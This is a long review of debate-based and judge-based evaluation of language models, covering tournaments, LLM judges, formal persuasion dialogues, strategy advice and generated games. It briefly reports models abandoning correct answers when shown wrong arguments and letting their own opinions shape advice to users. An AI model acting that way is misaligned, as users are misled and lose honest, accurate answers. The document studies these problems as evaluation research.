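They repeated a smaller tournament of four debaters with seven different judges. Six produced the same ranking. The seventh, Mistral 7B, kept failing to give its verdict in the required format, and the software then awarded the debate to Pro by default. Because every model had argued Pro equally often, the four finished almost tied, with 150, 151, 150 and 149 wins. Swapping roles prevented the faulty judge from producing a false ranking, but without the other six judges, the tie might have been mistaken for evidence that the models were equally good.

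### Scoring each turn

In 2025, Touché, an annual research competition on argumentation systems, scored every reply in a debate separately. A single verdict on the whole debate doesn't show where the loser went wrong. In the set-up described by Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues (2025) in *Overview of Touché 2025*, a simulated user states a claim taken from the Reddit forum Change My View, and the system being tested argues against it for up to five turns. Before each reply, the system searches a collection of about 300,000 arguments. Touché's *Retrieval-Augmented Debating 2025* gives "School uniforms are a good thing" as an example claim and limits replies to 60 words.

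Each reply passes or fails on four criteria, adapted from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation:

| Criterion | A reply passes if |
|---|---|
| Quantity | it contains at least one argument, and at most one of each type of attack and defence |
| Quality | it can be deduced from the arguments the system retrieved |
| Relation | it fits the conversation and opposes the user's position |
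| Manner | it is clear and precise |

The system always opposes the user, so the two never swap sides. Every system argues against the same 100 claims, so none gets an easier set. But without swapping sides, the test can't show whether a system argues well only when it agrees with its side.

In this test, a reply passes on "quality" if it follows from the retrieved arguments, even if those arguments are false. A true and well-reasoned reply fails if it goes beyond them. This definition has a large effect on the scores. The best system, built on GPT-4.1, passed 95% of the time on quantity, 82% on relation and 84% on manner, but only 17% on quality. A simple baseline that returned a retrieved claim unchanged passed 100% of the time on quality and 32% on relation. It averaged 62%, higher than all but two of the language-model systems.

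Teams could also submit judges, and the organisers compared these judges' verdicts with human experts' labels for 20 debates. None of the 13 submitted judges beat a program that passed every reply on every criterion. This is partly due to the measure used, the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a judge's passes that were right) with recall (the share of deserved passes that it gave). F1 gives no credit for correctly failing a reply, so a judge that passes everything scores better than it should.

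Only 24% of the labelled replies deserved a pass on quality. When the submitted judges passed a reply, they were right between 15% and 20% of the time, a lower precision than passing replies at random would have achieved.

The winning team's judging prompt, printed in *DS@GT at Touché* (Miyaguchi, Johnston and Potdar, 2025), suggests one reason. It defined quality as logical, coherent reasoning with accurate and well-supported claims, and it gave the judge the issue, the argument and the counter-argument, but not the retrieved arguments. The judge therefore applied a different standard from the experts and lacked the material needed to apply theirs. This makes the results poor evidence about how well models can judge faithfulness to a source. They do show that two judges can easily use the same word for different things, and that a fluent reply can pass when the judge cannot see the evidence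 behind it. Touché did not repeat the task the following year, according to the task list in *Overview of Touché 2026* (2026).

### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

One way to validate a debate test is to compare its ranking with an established one. Moniri and colleagues' test roughly reproduced Chatbot Arena's June 2024 ranking, which was based on a very large number of human votes. The normalised Kendall tau distance between the two rankings, which is the share of pairs placed in opposite orders, was 0.0833. Nine models make 36 pairs, so three pairs were in opposite orders.

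This saves an impressive amount of effort, but it is weak evidence that debate measures reasoning. The nine models ranged from Llama-2-7b to GPT-4, and almost any test on which larger and newer models do better would rank them similarly. Chatbot Arena is also a poor standard, because its users' votes may partly reflect style. When Moniri and colleagues asked the debate judge for the main reason behind its choices, it most often cited clarity and coherence. They acknowledge that a weak judge may reward models for seeming factual, and that Arena users may do the same.

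Three student volunteers also judged 50 debates between two of the Llama models and agreed with the GPT-4 judge 81% of the time. This makes it less likely that the verdicts were peculiar to GPT-4. But on most of those topics neither model had won both debates, so a student who shared the judge's preference for one side or one speaking position would also have agreed with it often.

Either a shared taste for style or a shared ability to recognise good reasoning could explain all of this agreement. Cao and Zhao's results slightly favour the second explanation, since their debate ranking also tracked accuracy on questions with known answers. But among models this far apart in ability, writing and reasoning probably improve together. A better test would compare models that write equally well but differ in accuracy, such as two versions of one model before and after training on a particular subject.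 If debate ranked those correctly, style would be a much less plausible explanation.

### Judges and debaters from one family

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so a judge may favour the style of models from its own developer or miss errors it would also make. Moniri and colleagues argue that their symmetric design prevents the judge from biasing the result. The design does prevent bias towards one side or speaking position, but it doesn't remove a judge's preference for its own model family, which affects both halves of a swap.

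Evidence for such a preference comes mostly from tests other than debate. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), most judges gave models from their own family too much credit, even with written criteria, but two Llama judges gave models from their family too little credit on a set of medical questions. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier work in which judges also favoured models that merely behaved like them. According to the same paper, a judge may rate related models highly because their answers are better, so a high score alone doesn't prove favouritism.

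The debates run by Cao and Zhao show little sign that model judges favor their own arguments. Mistral Large won 209 of its 300 debates when it was the judge, fewer than the 215 it won when GPT-4o judged or the 233 when GPT-4o mini did. In the main tournament, GPT-4o both judged and debated, and it finished fifth.

Shared errors among judges seem to be a bigger problem than judges favouring models from their own family. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026) reanalysed the Touché scores and found that the two Claude judges' scores correlated at 0.84 and the two GPT judges' at 0.77, so two judges from one family provide much less than twice the information of one. Small Llama judges agreed far less with the rest, but they were also weaker judges, so adding them for variety also adds less reliable scores.

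Judges from different model families can still make the same errors. In one debate, the simulated user argued that the Earth is not flat, citing photographs from space. The system was supposed to disagree, but it briefly mentioned doubts about photographs and then gave further evidence that the Earth is round. Its reply was fluent, relevant and true, but supported the user's side. The official annotators failed it on all four criteria, while six model judges from three developers passed it on all four.

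An evaluator can exclude judges from debates involving their own model family and publish each judge's verdicts separately, so that readers can see which judges disagreed. Only a check from outside the panel, such as human labels or a known answer, can catch errors that all current models share.

### Arguing a side and judging which side is right

A debate score measures how well a model argues for an assigned side, but it may be weak evidence that the model can tell someone asking for advice which side is right. DeepSeek V3 beat Mistral 7B while defending answers marked wrong, and those wins count fully towards its debate score. They are evidence that DeepSeek can build a case, but not that it would give a user the right answer.

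Before the debates, Carro and colleagues asked each model for its view on each question several times, in different words, and kept only the questions on which every model answered consistently. All four models won more often when they argued for the view they had given. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's view as clearer and more relevant.

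Carro and colleagues suggest an explanation: arguing against a belief takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, though they doubt that this carries over from people to language models. A simpler possibility is that the judge tended to share the debaters' opinions, which would fit its tendency to pick the same side of a question whoever argued it. A model defending its own view would then usually be defending the judge's view too, and could win with a weaker argument. Carro and colleagues didn't measure the judge's opinions, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

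If that explanation is right, the extra wins are poor evidence that honest arguments are easier to make. To test judgement directly, an evaluator has to ask the model which side is right, without assigning it a side or describing the audience, and compare its answer with something other than a debate verdict. Exam questions have official answers that can be used for this, but moral dilemmas have no equivalent.

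## Whether the winner of a debate is the better reasoner

A debate verdict is good evidence of reasoning only if better reasoners tend to win. Checking this requires a second measure of the same debaters. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, ranking 22 debaters by readers' votes and again by the rules of a formal dialogue game. The two rankings differed greatly. But the formal rules probably measured reluctance to give in as much as logic, so the difference is weaker evidence against using debate verdicts to measure reasoning than it seems.

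### Readers' votes and formal rules

Robinson and colleagues ran 192 debates on a platform they call PERSUASIO. Of these, 144 were between models, 36 between a person and a model, and 12 between two people. The people were 13 computer science undergraduates. The models were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Each model competed alone, as a team of agents that drafted and selected sentences, and as the same team with a database of political arguments. Every debate was about the trade-offs of government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. One debater took a left-wing position and the other a right-wing one, in turns of up to five sentences.

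For one ranking, online crowd workers read a four-turn excerpt from each of two debates and chose the more persuasive of two speakers who held the same political position. Seven workers judged each of 1,386 pairs of excerpts, for a total of 9,702 judgements. They never saw a whole debate, and they were not asked who had won.

The other ranking used rules adapted from *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006), which set them out for conversations in which people try to resolve a difference of opinion. Each sentence counts as one of six moves, and the platform keeps a list of the statements each debater is committed to.

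Suppose Ana and Ben are debating what a river town should do about floods. Ana *claims* that the town should move the 200 houses behind its flood wall, and Ben claims that it should not. Ben then asks *why*. Ana has to give a reason or back down, so she makes a *since* move, saying that the town should move the houses since the new site never floods. This adds a premise to her commitments. Ben produces a map that shows the new site on the flood plain too. If Ana *retracts* the premise, she can look for another reason and the debate continues. Ben can likewise *concede* a minor point, such as that the wall is old, without losing. But if Ana retracts her original claim or concedes Ben's, the debate ends and Ben wins. The sixth move, a *question*, asks for the opponent's opinion without demanding a reason.

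If nobody had won after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes in debates involving a person, the debate was a draw and each side got half a win. Robinson and colleagues then calculated Bradley-Terry ratings from the debate results and, separately, from the readers' votes. These are some of the resulting ranks:

| Debater | Rank with readers | Rank under the formal rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, team with database | 1 | 13 |
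| Grok 3, team with database | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, alone | 3 | 4 |
| Grok 3, team | 4 | 3 |
| Mistral Medium, team with database | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral Medium, alone | 8 | 2 |
| Grok 3, alone | 9 | 12 |
| Student 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Student 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Student 9 | 22 | 10 |

Readers ranked the nine model configurations in the top nine places. Under the formal rules, a student whom readers had ranked 15th came first, and the readers' favourite fell to 13th. For all three models, readers ranked the team with the database above the model working alone, but the team ranked lower under the formal rules. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the polish that makes model-written arguments compelling is not a reliable sign of sound logic.

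### What the formal rules reward

Robinson and colleagues call the second ranking "logical", but when Ana gives a reason, the platform records it without testing whether it is true or supports her claim. She can lose only by giving up her original claim or accepting Ben's, so a debater who never does either will at worst draw.

If debaters lose whenever they give up their claim, a bad reasoner can rank above a good one. Suppose two debaters each face one serious objection in each of 20 debates. Ten of the objections are sound and refute the debater's claim, and the rest are unsound. A careful debater gives up the claim after eight of the sound objections and one of the unsound ones, and so loses nine debates. A stubborn debater gives it up after one of each and loses two. The stubborn debater ranks higher, although it responded correctly in only 10 of the 20 debates and the careful one did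 so in 17.

Conceding also serves the purpose Prakken gives for these dialogues, which is to resolve a difference of opinion. If Ana is wrong and says so at once, she and Ben no longer disagree. It is reasonable to record that Ben won, but Ana's loss is not evidence that she reasoned badly.

The way PERSUASIO identified concessions makes the ranking even harder to interpret. Each model decided for itself whether it had lost. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some models may be more willing than others to admit defeat, and that a neutral adjudicator might have produced different results. The prompts for the agent teams also listed conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves, which discouraged both. For the students, GPT-4o labelled each sentence. On a test set of 60 sentences, its average F1 score across the six moves was only about 0.6. It mostly confused "why" with "question",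 neither of which can end a debate. But even excluding these two moves, its score was about 0.75, so it may have missed some concessions or found some that nobody made.

Models differ greatly in how easily an argument can change their answers. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice exam questions. When a model answered correctly, it was shown an argument for a wrong option and asked again. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3%. In trials where different models wrote the arguments, the challenged model's identity explained 76.7% of the variance in these rates and the writer's identity explained 12%. If debates work the same way, a win under PERSUASIO's rules is better evidence of how easily the loser gives way than of how well the winner argues.

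Arguments still made a difference, since the share of abandoned answers rose by up to 23.6 percentage points when Nikeghbal and colleagues picked the most effective argument for each question. However, they ran the models with reasoning modes switched off. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade, so the newest models may concede less often.

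People, too, concede without being convinced. In one set of debates in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025), people argued with GPT-4 Turbo about topics they had chosen. They conceded in 10 of the 28 debates, but only 11% of participants reported having changed their minds. Some probably conceded because they were tired of arguing.

Conceding is not a sign of good reasoning in itself. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) reports that models that are too agreeable can reach consensus before they find the right answer, and that their debate can be less accurate than a single model working alone. According to Nikeghbal and colleagues, *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models often defer to a counter-argument in conversation even when they can pick the right answer after seeing both arguments side by side. In those cases, the model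 concedes because of how the argument is presented, not because the argument is better.

An evaluator therefore needs to know how often a debater concedes to both sound and unsound objections. Nikeghbal and colleagues measured only how models respond to arguments for wrong answers. Robinson and colleagues have released their transcripts, so independent judges could mark whether each concession was justified. That would show whether the students and models at the top of the formal ranking had defended their claims well or just refused to drop them.

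### How much the two rankings disagree

Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance. Robinson and colleagues describe their study as exploratory and report no significance tests. But their published ranks show which kinds of debaters the two rankings place in different orders:

| Pairs of debaters | Number of pairs | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Two students | 78 | 39 (50%) |
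| Two model configurations | 36 | 22 (61%) |
| A student and a model | 117 | 27 (23%) |

Two unrelated rankings would place about half of all pairs in opposite orders. These two rankings did so for half of the student pairs and slightly more than half of the model pairs. They agree mainly that models tend to rank above students. Even under the formal rules, the model ranks above the student in 90 of the 117 mixed pairs, and students fill the bottom eight places. This is hard to reconcile with Robinson and colleagues' description of the models as falling "sharply" in the logical ranking while humans show "the opposite pattern".

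The table would look the same whether persuasive writing and logical strength are unrelated among these students or the formal ranking is mostly noise. The 13 students made 60 appearances, fewer than five each. If 13 equally good debaters each had five debates with even odds, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one of them won all five. Student 10's first place is therefore weak evidence of unusual skill. Gaps in the schedule are also a problem. Mistral Medium came second when working alone, but it never debated a person in that configuration. Student 2, who came sixth, argued only the left-wing side, so if one side was easier to argue, swapping sides could not balance that out.

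The readers' ranking rests on much more data. Individual readers often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.188), so a single reader's choice between two excerpts is very weak evidence. But each pair of debaters received 42 votes, and averaging that many cancels out much of the noise. The rankings from women's votes alone and men's votes alone were both close to the overall ranking, though partly because the overall ranking includes those same votes. The readers' preference for the models therefore looks real, but it could just as easily be a response to polished prose as to good arguments.

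The result has other limitations. Some students said they did not know the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions, which probably weakened their arguments. All the debates were on one topic, and the models are now old. Robinson and colleagues suggest that models lose under formal rules because they generate text piece by piece and can't plan ahead, and because training on human preferences favours polish, but their experiment doesn't test either explanation.

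### Experienced debaters

Stronger human opponents did much better with human judges. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B debated 20 experienced debaters and won 51.2% of the debates. It ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average performance score. Chance could easily move a win rate over 100 debates by several points, so the model and its opponents were about level. The humans averaged five debates each, which makes their individual ranks rough.

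Raters also scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities. The model generally scored higher on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality. It scored about the same as the humans on most aspects of substance, including evidence, originality and convincingness.

The model scored higher than the humans on presentation and the same on substance, but it didn't win well over half its debates, as it should have if raters gave presentation a lot of weight. Polish may therefore matter less to a debate's result than the ranking by PERSUASIO's readers suggests, or the humans may have had strengths that the 11 scores missed. The scores also record only impressions, so the two sides' evidence may have differed in accuracy despite getting equal marks.

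The two studies therefore support different conclusions. In PERSUASIO, readers placed every model above every student, but the students' weakness as debaters could explain this as well as the models' polish could. Its evidence that the models' logic was worse than their prose depends entirely on the formal rules. In *This House Debates AI*, the same people rated both presentation and substance, and the model was better than experienced humans on presentation and about equal on substance. This suggests that its presentation made its reasoning look somewhat better than it was, but not that it reasoned worse than those humans.

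Newer models may now be more persuasive than human experts, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had models and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, try to change people's opinions in text chats. Although the debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance, the models moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further.

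Much of this lead came from how much the models could write. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost instantly. The researchers then used the model that had beaten the debaters to coach 43 of them, and its lead over this group was 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the model to human length and speed, the lead fell to zero. Its messages were therefore about as persuasive as an expert's, and it won by fitting more into each conversation. A debate with strict word limits might be much closer.

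Persuading someone is also weak evidence of being right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had models talk with participants for up to five minutes and argue for assigned answers to questions about subjects such as physics, probability and logic. Every question had a correct answer, but arguing for it made the models more persuasive only when participants were already very confident in their own answers.

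### Questions about the debate

Another way to test reasoning is to ask a model about the arguments in a debate. De Wynter and Yuan collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. In 41 of them, at least one model followed a set of formal debating rules. Five professional annotators judged whether each argument gave reasons, whether those reasons were relevant, how strong the argument was and who won the debate. Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, answered the same questions.

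On some questions, the models matched the annotators' labels up to 81% of the time. But they tended to overuse one label, which produces many matches by chance. Weighted kappa, which corrects for this, ranged from 0 to 0.6 depending on the model and the question. Among the annotators, kappa averaged 0.86 on questions about the arguments but only 0.41 on who won.

| | Annotators | Models, on average |
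|---|---|---|
| Chose the second player, a model, as the winner | 37% | 62% |
| Chose the player whose arguments they had scored higher | 73% | 55% |

The annotators also judged 24% of the debates to be draws, while no model did so for more than 4%. De Wynter and Yuan conclude that models can keep up a persuasive debate without understanding it. In 2025 they argued that an agent that can do this does not need to know what it is talking about, but the published version, de Wynter and Yuan (2026), only questions whether it needs to show that it knows.

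However, De Wynter and Yuan had one set of models debate and another answer the questions, so that no model would favour its own text. This was a sensible precaution, but it means they never observed the same model debate well and then misunderstand the debate. A direct test would question each model about a debate it had just taken part in.

A model can disagree with the annotators without misunderstanding the text. Some models often labelled a passage "not an argument" where the annotators saw one, which could reflect a stricter definition. Choosing a winner with a lower total score can also be reasonable, because adding up scores favours whoever makes more arguments, and one decisive point can outweigh several decent ones. The annotators' own choice of winner did not match their scores 27% of the time. The results are still a good reason not to use these particular models as debate judges,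 especially given how often they picked the model as the winner.

De Wynter and Yuan also tested how much an audience's reaction depends on who it thinks is speaking. They turned the transcripts into audio with two similar voices and played them to three groups of five people. Listeners who didn't know that AI was involved reported changing their minds 62% of the time, compared with about 34% in the two groups that knew. The arguments can't explain the difference, since all the groups heard the same ones, but with only five people in each group, it could come from who happened to be in them.

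### Confidence in winning

A debater's own confidence is a poor guide to who is winning. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models privately estimated their chance of victory at the opening, rebuttal and closing stages. Each debate has one winner, so accurate estimates would average 50%. Unless the researchers reminded the models of this, the averages started well above 50%. With or without the reminder, they rose as the debates went on:

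| Debate | Confidence at the opening | Confidence at the closing |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| A model against a copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| The same, after a reminder that the chance is 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended more than 75% confident of winning, so at least one had to be wrong. Comparing the two sides' confidence can reveal overconfidence without deciding who won, which is useful because the study's model judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

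People are overconfident in debates too. In earlier research, American college debaters put their chance of winning at about 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did. Part of the models' confidence may come from playing the role of someone who expects to win. But when a prompt asked the model to consider how its opponent could win, its confidence rose less, by about three points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. Without that prompt, the models were probably giving too little weight to the opponent's case.

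These debaters became more confident after reading several opposing arguments, whereas many of the models that Nikeghbal and colleagues tested on exam questions gave up correct answers after reading just one. The experiments used different models, but the instructions probably matter too, because only the debaters had a side to defend. A model's firmness in a debate may therefore come from its assigned role, and a judge can learn little from it about whether the model's position is right.

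## Strategy prompts and the judging of plans

Debate tests usually assign the sides, but a strategy prompt lets the model choose. Its choice is weak evidence of its judgement when nobody knows which option is right, as with the river town deciding between a higher flood wall and moving 200 houses. Evaluators can still change the facts and see whether the advice changes, or let the model carry out its strategy. They can also ask the model to judge finished plans, then compare its verdicts with experts' opinions.

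### The changed-facts test

Good advice should change when a decisive fact changes and stay the same when only irrelevant wording changes. An evaluator can test this with two easy cases that have opposite answers, without having to solve a hard strategic problem.

Suppose two firms each sell a water pump for £1,000. Each can afford either a new factory, which would let it cut the price to £850, or a redesign that would halve breakdowns.

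- Firm A sells to towns that must by law buy the cheapest pump that meets a national standard. Its only rival charges £900.
- Firm B sells to mines, where each breakdown costs £50,000. Its only rival charges £600.

Firm A should build the factory, because a price of £850 undercuts its rival and the towns can't pay extra for reliability. Firm B should redesign the pump, because £850 is still more than its rival charges and a mine that avoids one breakdown saves the price of 50 pumps.

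The evaluator then writes a second version of each prompt with the two options in the opposite order. Models with different habits would produce these results:

| How the model chooses | Advice changes between the firms | Advice changes when the options are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By the facts | 100% | 0% |
| Always the redesign | 0% | 0% |
| Always the option listed first | 0% | 100% |
| At random | 50% | 50% |

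Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives 100 points for the model that uses the facts and zero or less for the others. An evaluator who measured only stability would give full marks to the model that always recommends the redesign. The direction of the change matters too, because if it were ignored, a model that got both firms wrong would also score 100.

Constructed cases have to be simple for the answer to be clear, so a model could pass them and still do badly when several facts favor different plans. The evaluator can also be wrong about which fact is decisive. For example, if Firm A's rival could easily drop its price to £800, the factory would look much less attractive.

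A model may also give different advice when it receives exactly the same prompt twice, so evaluators need to measure that variation first. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) did this for seven models while testing whether their advice changed when the same odds were described as gains or losses, such as a 90% chance of survival or a 10% chance of death. Recommendations changed category in about 34% of comparisons when the wording switched between gains and losses, but in only 7% when the same wording was repeated. Putting the probabilities into one standard form also reduced the 34% to about 7%, which suggests that the wording caused nearly all of the extra changes. Most of the changes were between making a recommendation and withholding one, so an evaluator who counted only complete reversals would have missed them.

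The effect of option order matters less when the options are equally good, because something has to break the tie. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave models choices in which any option was acceptable, and the models chose the first option more often than expected in 265 of 711 comparisons. This preference is harmless there, but it causes errors if it also leads models to choose the first option when the facts support the second.

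What the user wants can also be a decisive fact. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), models told to argue for a position did so faithfully, whatever their own opinion was. When a user asked for advice on the same topics, the models responded less to the user's stated preference, but their own opinions influenced them as much as before. A model that can argue either side in a debate may therefore still push its own view when someone asks what to do.

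### Fashionable advice

An experiment on business strategy comes close to a changed-facts test. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Harvard Business Review, March 2026), Romasanta, Thomas and Levina asked seven models to choose between two options in each of seven common business dilemmas. One was whether to sell something distinctive at a higher price ("differentiation") or a standard product cheaply ("commoditization"). The others were whether to use technology to help workers or replace them, favour long-term or short-term results, centralise authority or not, compete or collaborate, innovate radically or gradually, and explore new markets or exploit existing ones.

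Each model answered each dilemma 50 times. On most dilemmas, nearly all the models tended to give the same answer, favoring differentiation, helping workers and the long term. Their answers differed much only on the choice between exploring and exploiting. Romasanta and colleagues call the shared answers "trendslop", meaning advice that follows management fashion instead of the situation.

They then tried to shift GPT-5's preferences in two sets of more than 15,000 trials. In one set they varied the prompt, for example by reversing the options, asking for pros and cons or promising a reward. In the other they varied the company, from a tech startup to a traditional construction firm, and how much detail they gave about it.

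| What the researchers varied | Change in the share of answers showing the usual preference |
|---|---|
| Prompt, for differentiation and for helping workers | less than 2% |
| Prompt, for the other five dilemmas | 22% on average, up or down |
| Order of the options | down 19% |
| Company context | 11% on average, up or down |

The order of the options should not have affected GPT-5's choices, but it affected them more than the description of the company did. Romasanta and colleagues conclude that neither better prompts nor more context will fix the problem.

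However, a uniform preference is not always an error. Suppose the long-term option is right for 60% of companies, and the prompt doesn't reveal which kind of company this is. An adviser who always recommends the long term is right 60% of the time. One who recommends it at random in 60% of runs is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. The first adviser does better by giving the same answer in all 50 runs, and seven good advisers would all give that answer. Romasanta and colleagues expected neutral models to cluster near the middle, but when a model is forced to choose with few facts, an even split may just mean the model is guessing.

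In the Fortune report *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, Rogelberg (2026) explains that the researchers expected advice based on the details to vary between situations. It should vary if the details determine the right choice, but knowing that a company is a bank or a nonprofit doesn't determine whether it should centralise, and the article doesn't identify the right choice for each context. An 11% shift is far too small if half the companies should have gone against the usual preference, but it may be about right if very few should have. Firms A and B avoid this problem because the facts about each one determine the answer.

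The wording of the options may also have influenced the models. The article describes differentiation as investing in "unique value propositions" and commoditization as accepting "price-taker status". If the prompts used similar language, the models may have been avoiding an unattractive description rather than low prices. Romasanta and colleagues attribute the models' choices to the connotations of such words, which they think the models learned from business writing online. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of wording. An evaluator could test it by describing both strategies in equally plain terms, such as "charge less than competitors" and "charge more for a better product".

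The study is therefore good evidence that models tend to choose the same options and that the order of the options affects GPT-5's choice, but weaker evidence that the advice was wrong.

### Answers that recommend both options

When Romasanta and colleagues let ChatGPT answer freely, it often recommended both options, such as differentiation and low costs. They call this the "hybrid trap". Each strategy requires different skills and equipment, and strategy scholars have long warned that a company pursuing both can end up "stuck in the middle", neither cheap enough nor distinctive enough.

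Judges can easily overrate an answer that lists the advantages of each option but doesn't tell the user which to choose, even when that was the question. The answer seems balanced because it covers every option, and part of its advice will turn out to be right whatever happens later.

Recommending both options is sometimes reasonable. A large company can run a premium brand and a budget brand, and many firms improve existing products while looking for new ones. An evaluator can distinguish a real combination from a refusal to choose by including a limit, such as a budget, in the prompt. Firm A can afford only one investment, so "build the factory and redesign the pump" is bad advice. If the evaluator doubles the budget, the same advice might be good. A model that recommends both in each case has not taken the budget into account.

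When a strategy prompt sets no explicit limit, a judge can ask what the plan would give up. "Build the factory now and delay the redesign until the factory has paid for itself" is a decision the firm can follow, but "balance cost and quality" is not.

### Playing a strategy out

An evaluator doesn't have to judge a written recommendation if the model can act on its strategy. For *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates two-player card games with betting. One player's gain is the other's loss, and each player sees only some of the cards. Models are trained on a great deal of text about poker, but they can't have memorised advice about a game the program has just created.

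One of these games uses only eight cards. Each player gets three cards and ten chips, and must bet three chips at the start. Between two rounds of betting, a player may look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. The players later draw another card, and the cards they hold determine which further moves they can make. The player with the higher total of card ranks wins, with three points added for a pair of jacks and three subtracted for each king.

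A player used to ordinary poker might overvalue the kings. To play well, a model has to work out whether seeing a card is worth the average cost of half a chip, and how it will use the information later.

Shadarevian and colleagues had 12 models play 40,412 matches across 50 games. Each deal came in a pair, with the models exchanging seats, which works like a side swap in a debate. To estimate each model's strength α, they used

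chips won by i − chips won by j = αi − αj + luck

This resembles a Bradley-Terry rating, except that it uses the size of the win.

| Model | Estimated strength (chips per game) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
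| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Llama 3.3 70B is 3.28. Since each chip a player wins comes from the other player, GPT-6 Astra should win about half that, or 1.6 chips per game, from Llama. The intervals for the top four overlap, so there is no clear leader.

A polished explanation doesn't improve a model's score in these games. For 27 of them, the researchers could also calculate perfect play. The strongest models matched its results, while weaker ones lost to it. The gaps between models were largest in games where the best move depended on how the rest of the deal would unfold. In separate tests against fixed computer programs, telling a model the program's strategy improved its result by about 0.7 chips per game, so the models could use a decisive fact when given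 one.

The results also seem to extend beyond betting. The ranking predicted performance in six new games better than a ranking of general ability did. These games included a board game, a market and a negotiation, but the same system had generated them, so they are still much tidier than a real market or negotiation.

Even here the evaluator has to decide what success means. When Shadarevian and colleagues counted wins instead of chips, the ranking of the models changed somewhat (correlation 0.77). The models were instructed to maximise chips, and a good way to do that may be to lose small amounts often and win a few large pots.

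It is also hard to tell from the result of a game why a strategy failed. A judge reading a written plan can notice a false assumption or an overlooked objection, and the writer can fix it. A lost game might reflect bad cards, one careless bet or a hopeless strategy, and it takes many matches to tell which. Shadarevian and colleagues therefore had a model judge read the players' reasoning. Models that planned further ahead, or thought more about hidden cards, tended to do better in games that called for it. This suggests that the written reasoning was related to good play, although stronger models may simply do more of this reasoning and also play better.

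Most strategy prompts don't have fixed rules, as a game does. An evaluator could simulate a thousand years of floods for the river town, but would have to put a number on the misery of leaving a family home, and the best strategy would depend on that number. A written plan can at least include an argument about what the number should be.

### Comparing research proposals

When a plan can't be tested first, someone has to judge from the text whether it is worth trying. Researchers do this whenever they choose their next project, and AI developers would like models to help. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

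Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. This took about ten minutes per proposal.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Partners who had merely talked each other into the same view would therefore not raise the agreement figures, which were low:

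| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Two researchers would agree 50% of the time by chance. Discussion did not improve agreement overall, and agreement was clearly above chance only for judgements that researchers felt strongly about afterwards. Even the rise from 59% to 68% could be due to chance, because it rests on 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. Baig and colleagues found that discussion exposed simple mistakes, such as misreading a proposal, so it may have helped researchers recognise which opinions deserved confidence.

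The final test included a pair of proposals only if a researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. It also limited how often the same proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

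Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, agreeing with the labels 60% of the time, and the lowest score was about 41%. A model that guesses on all 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the chance of at least one reaching 60% would have been about even, so the top score alone is weak evidence of any skill.

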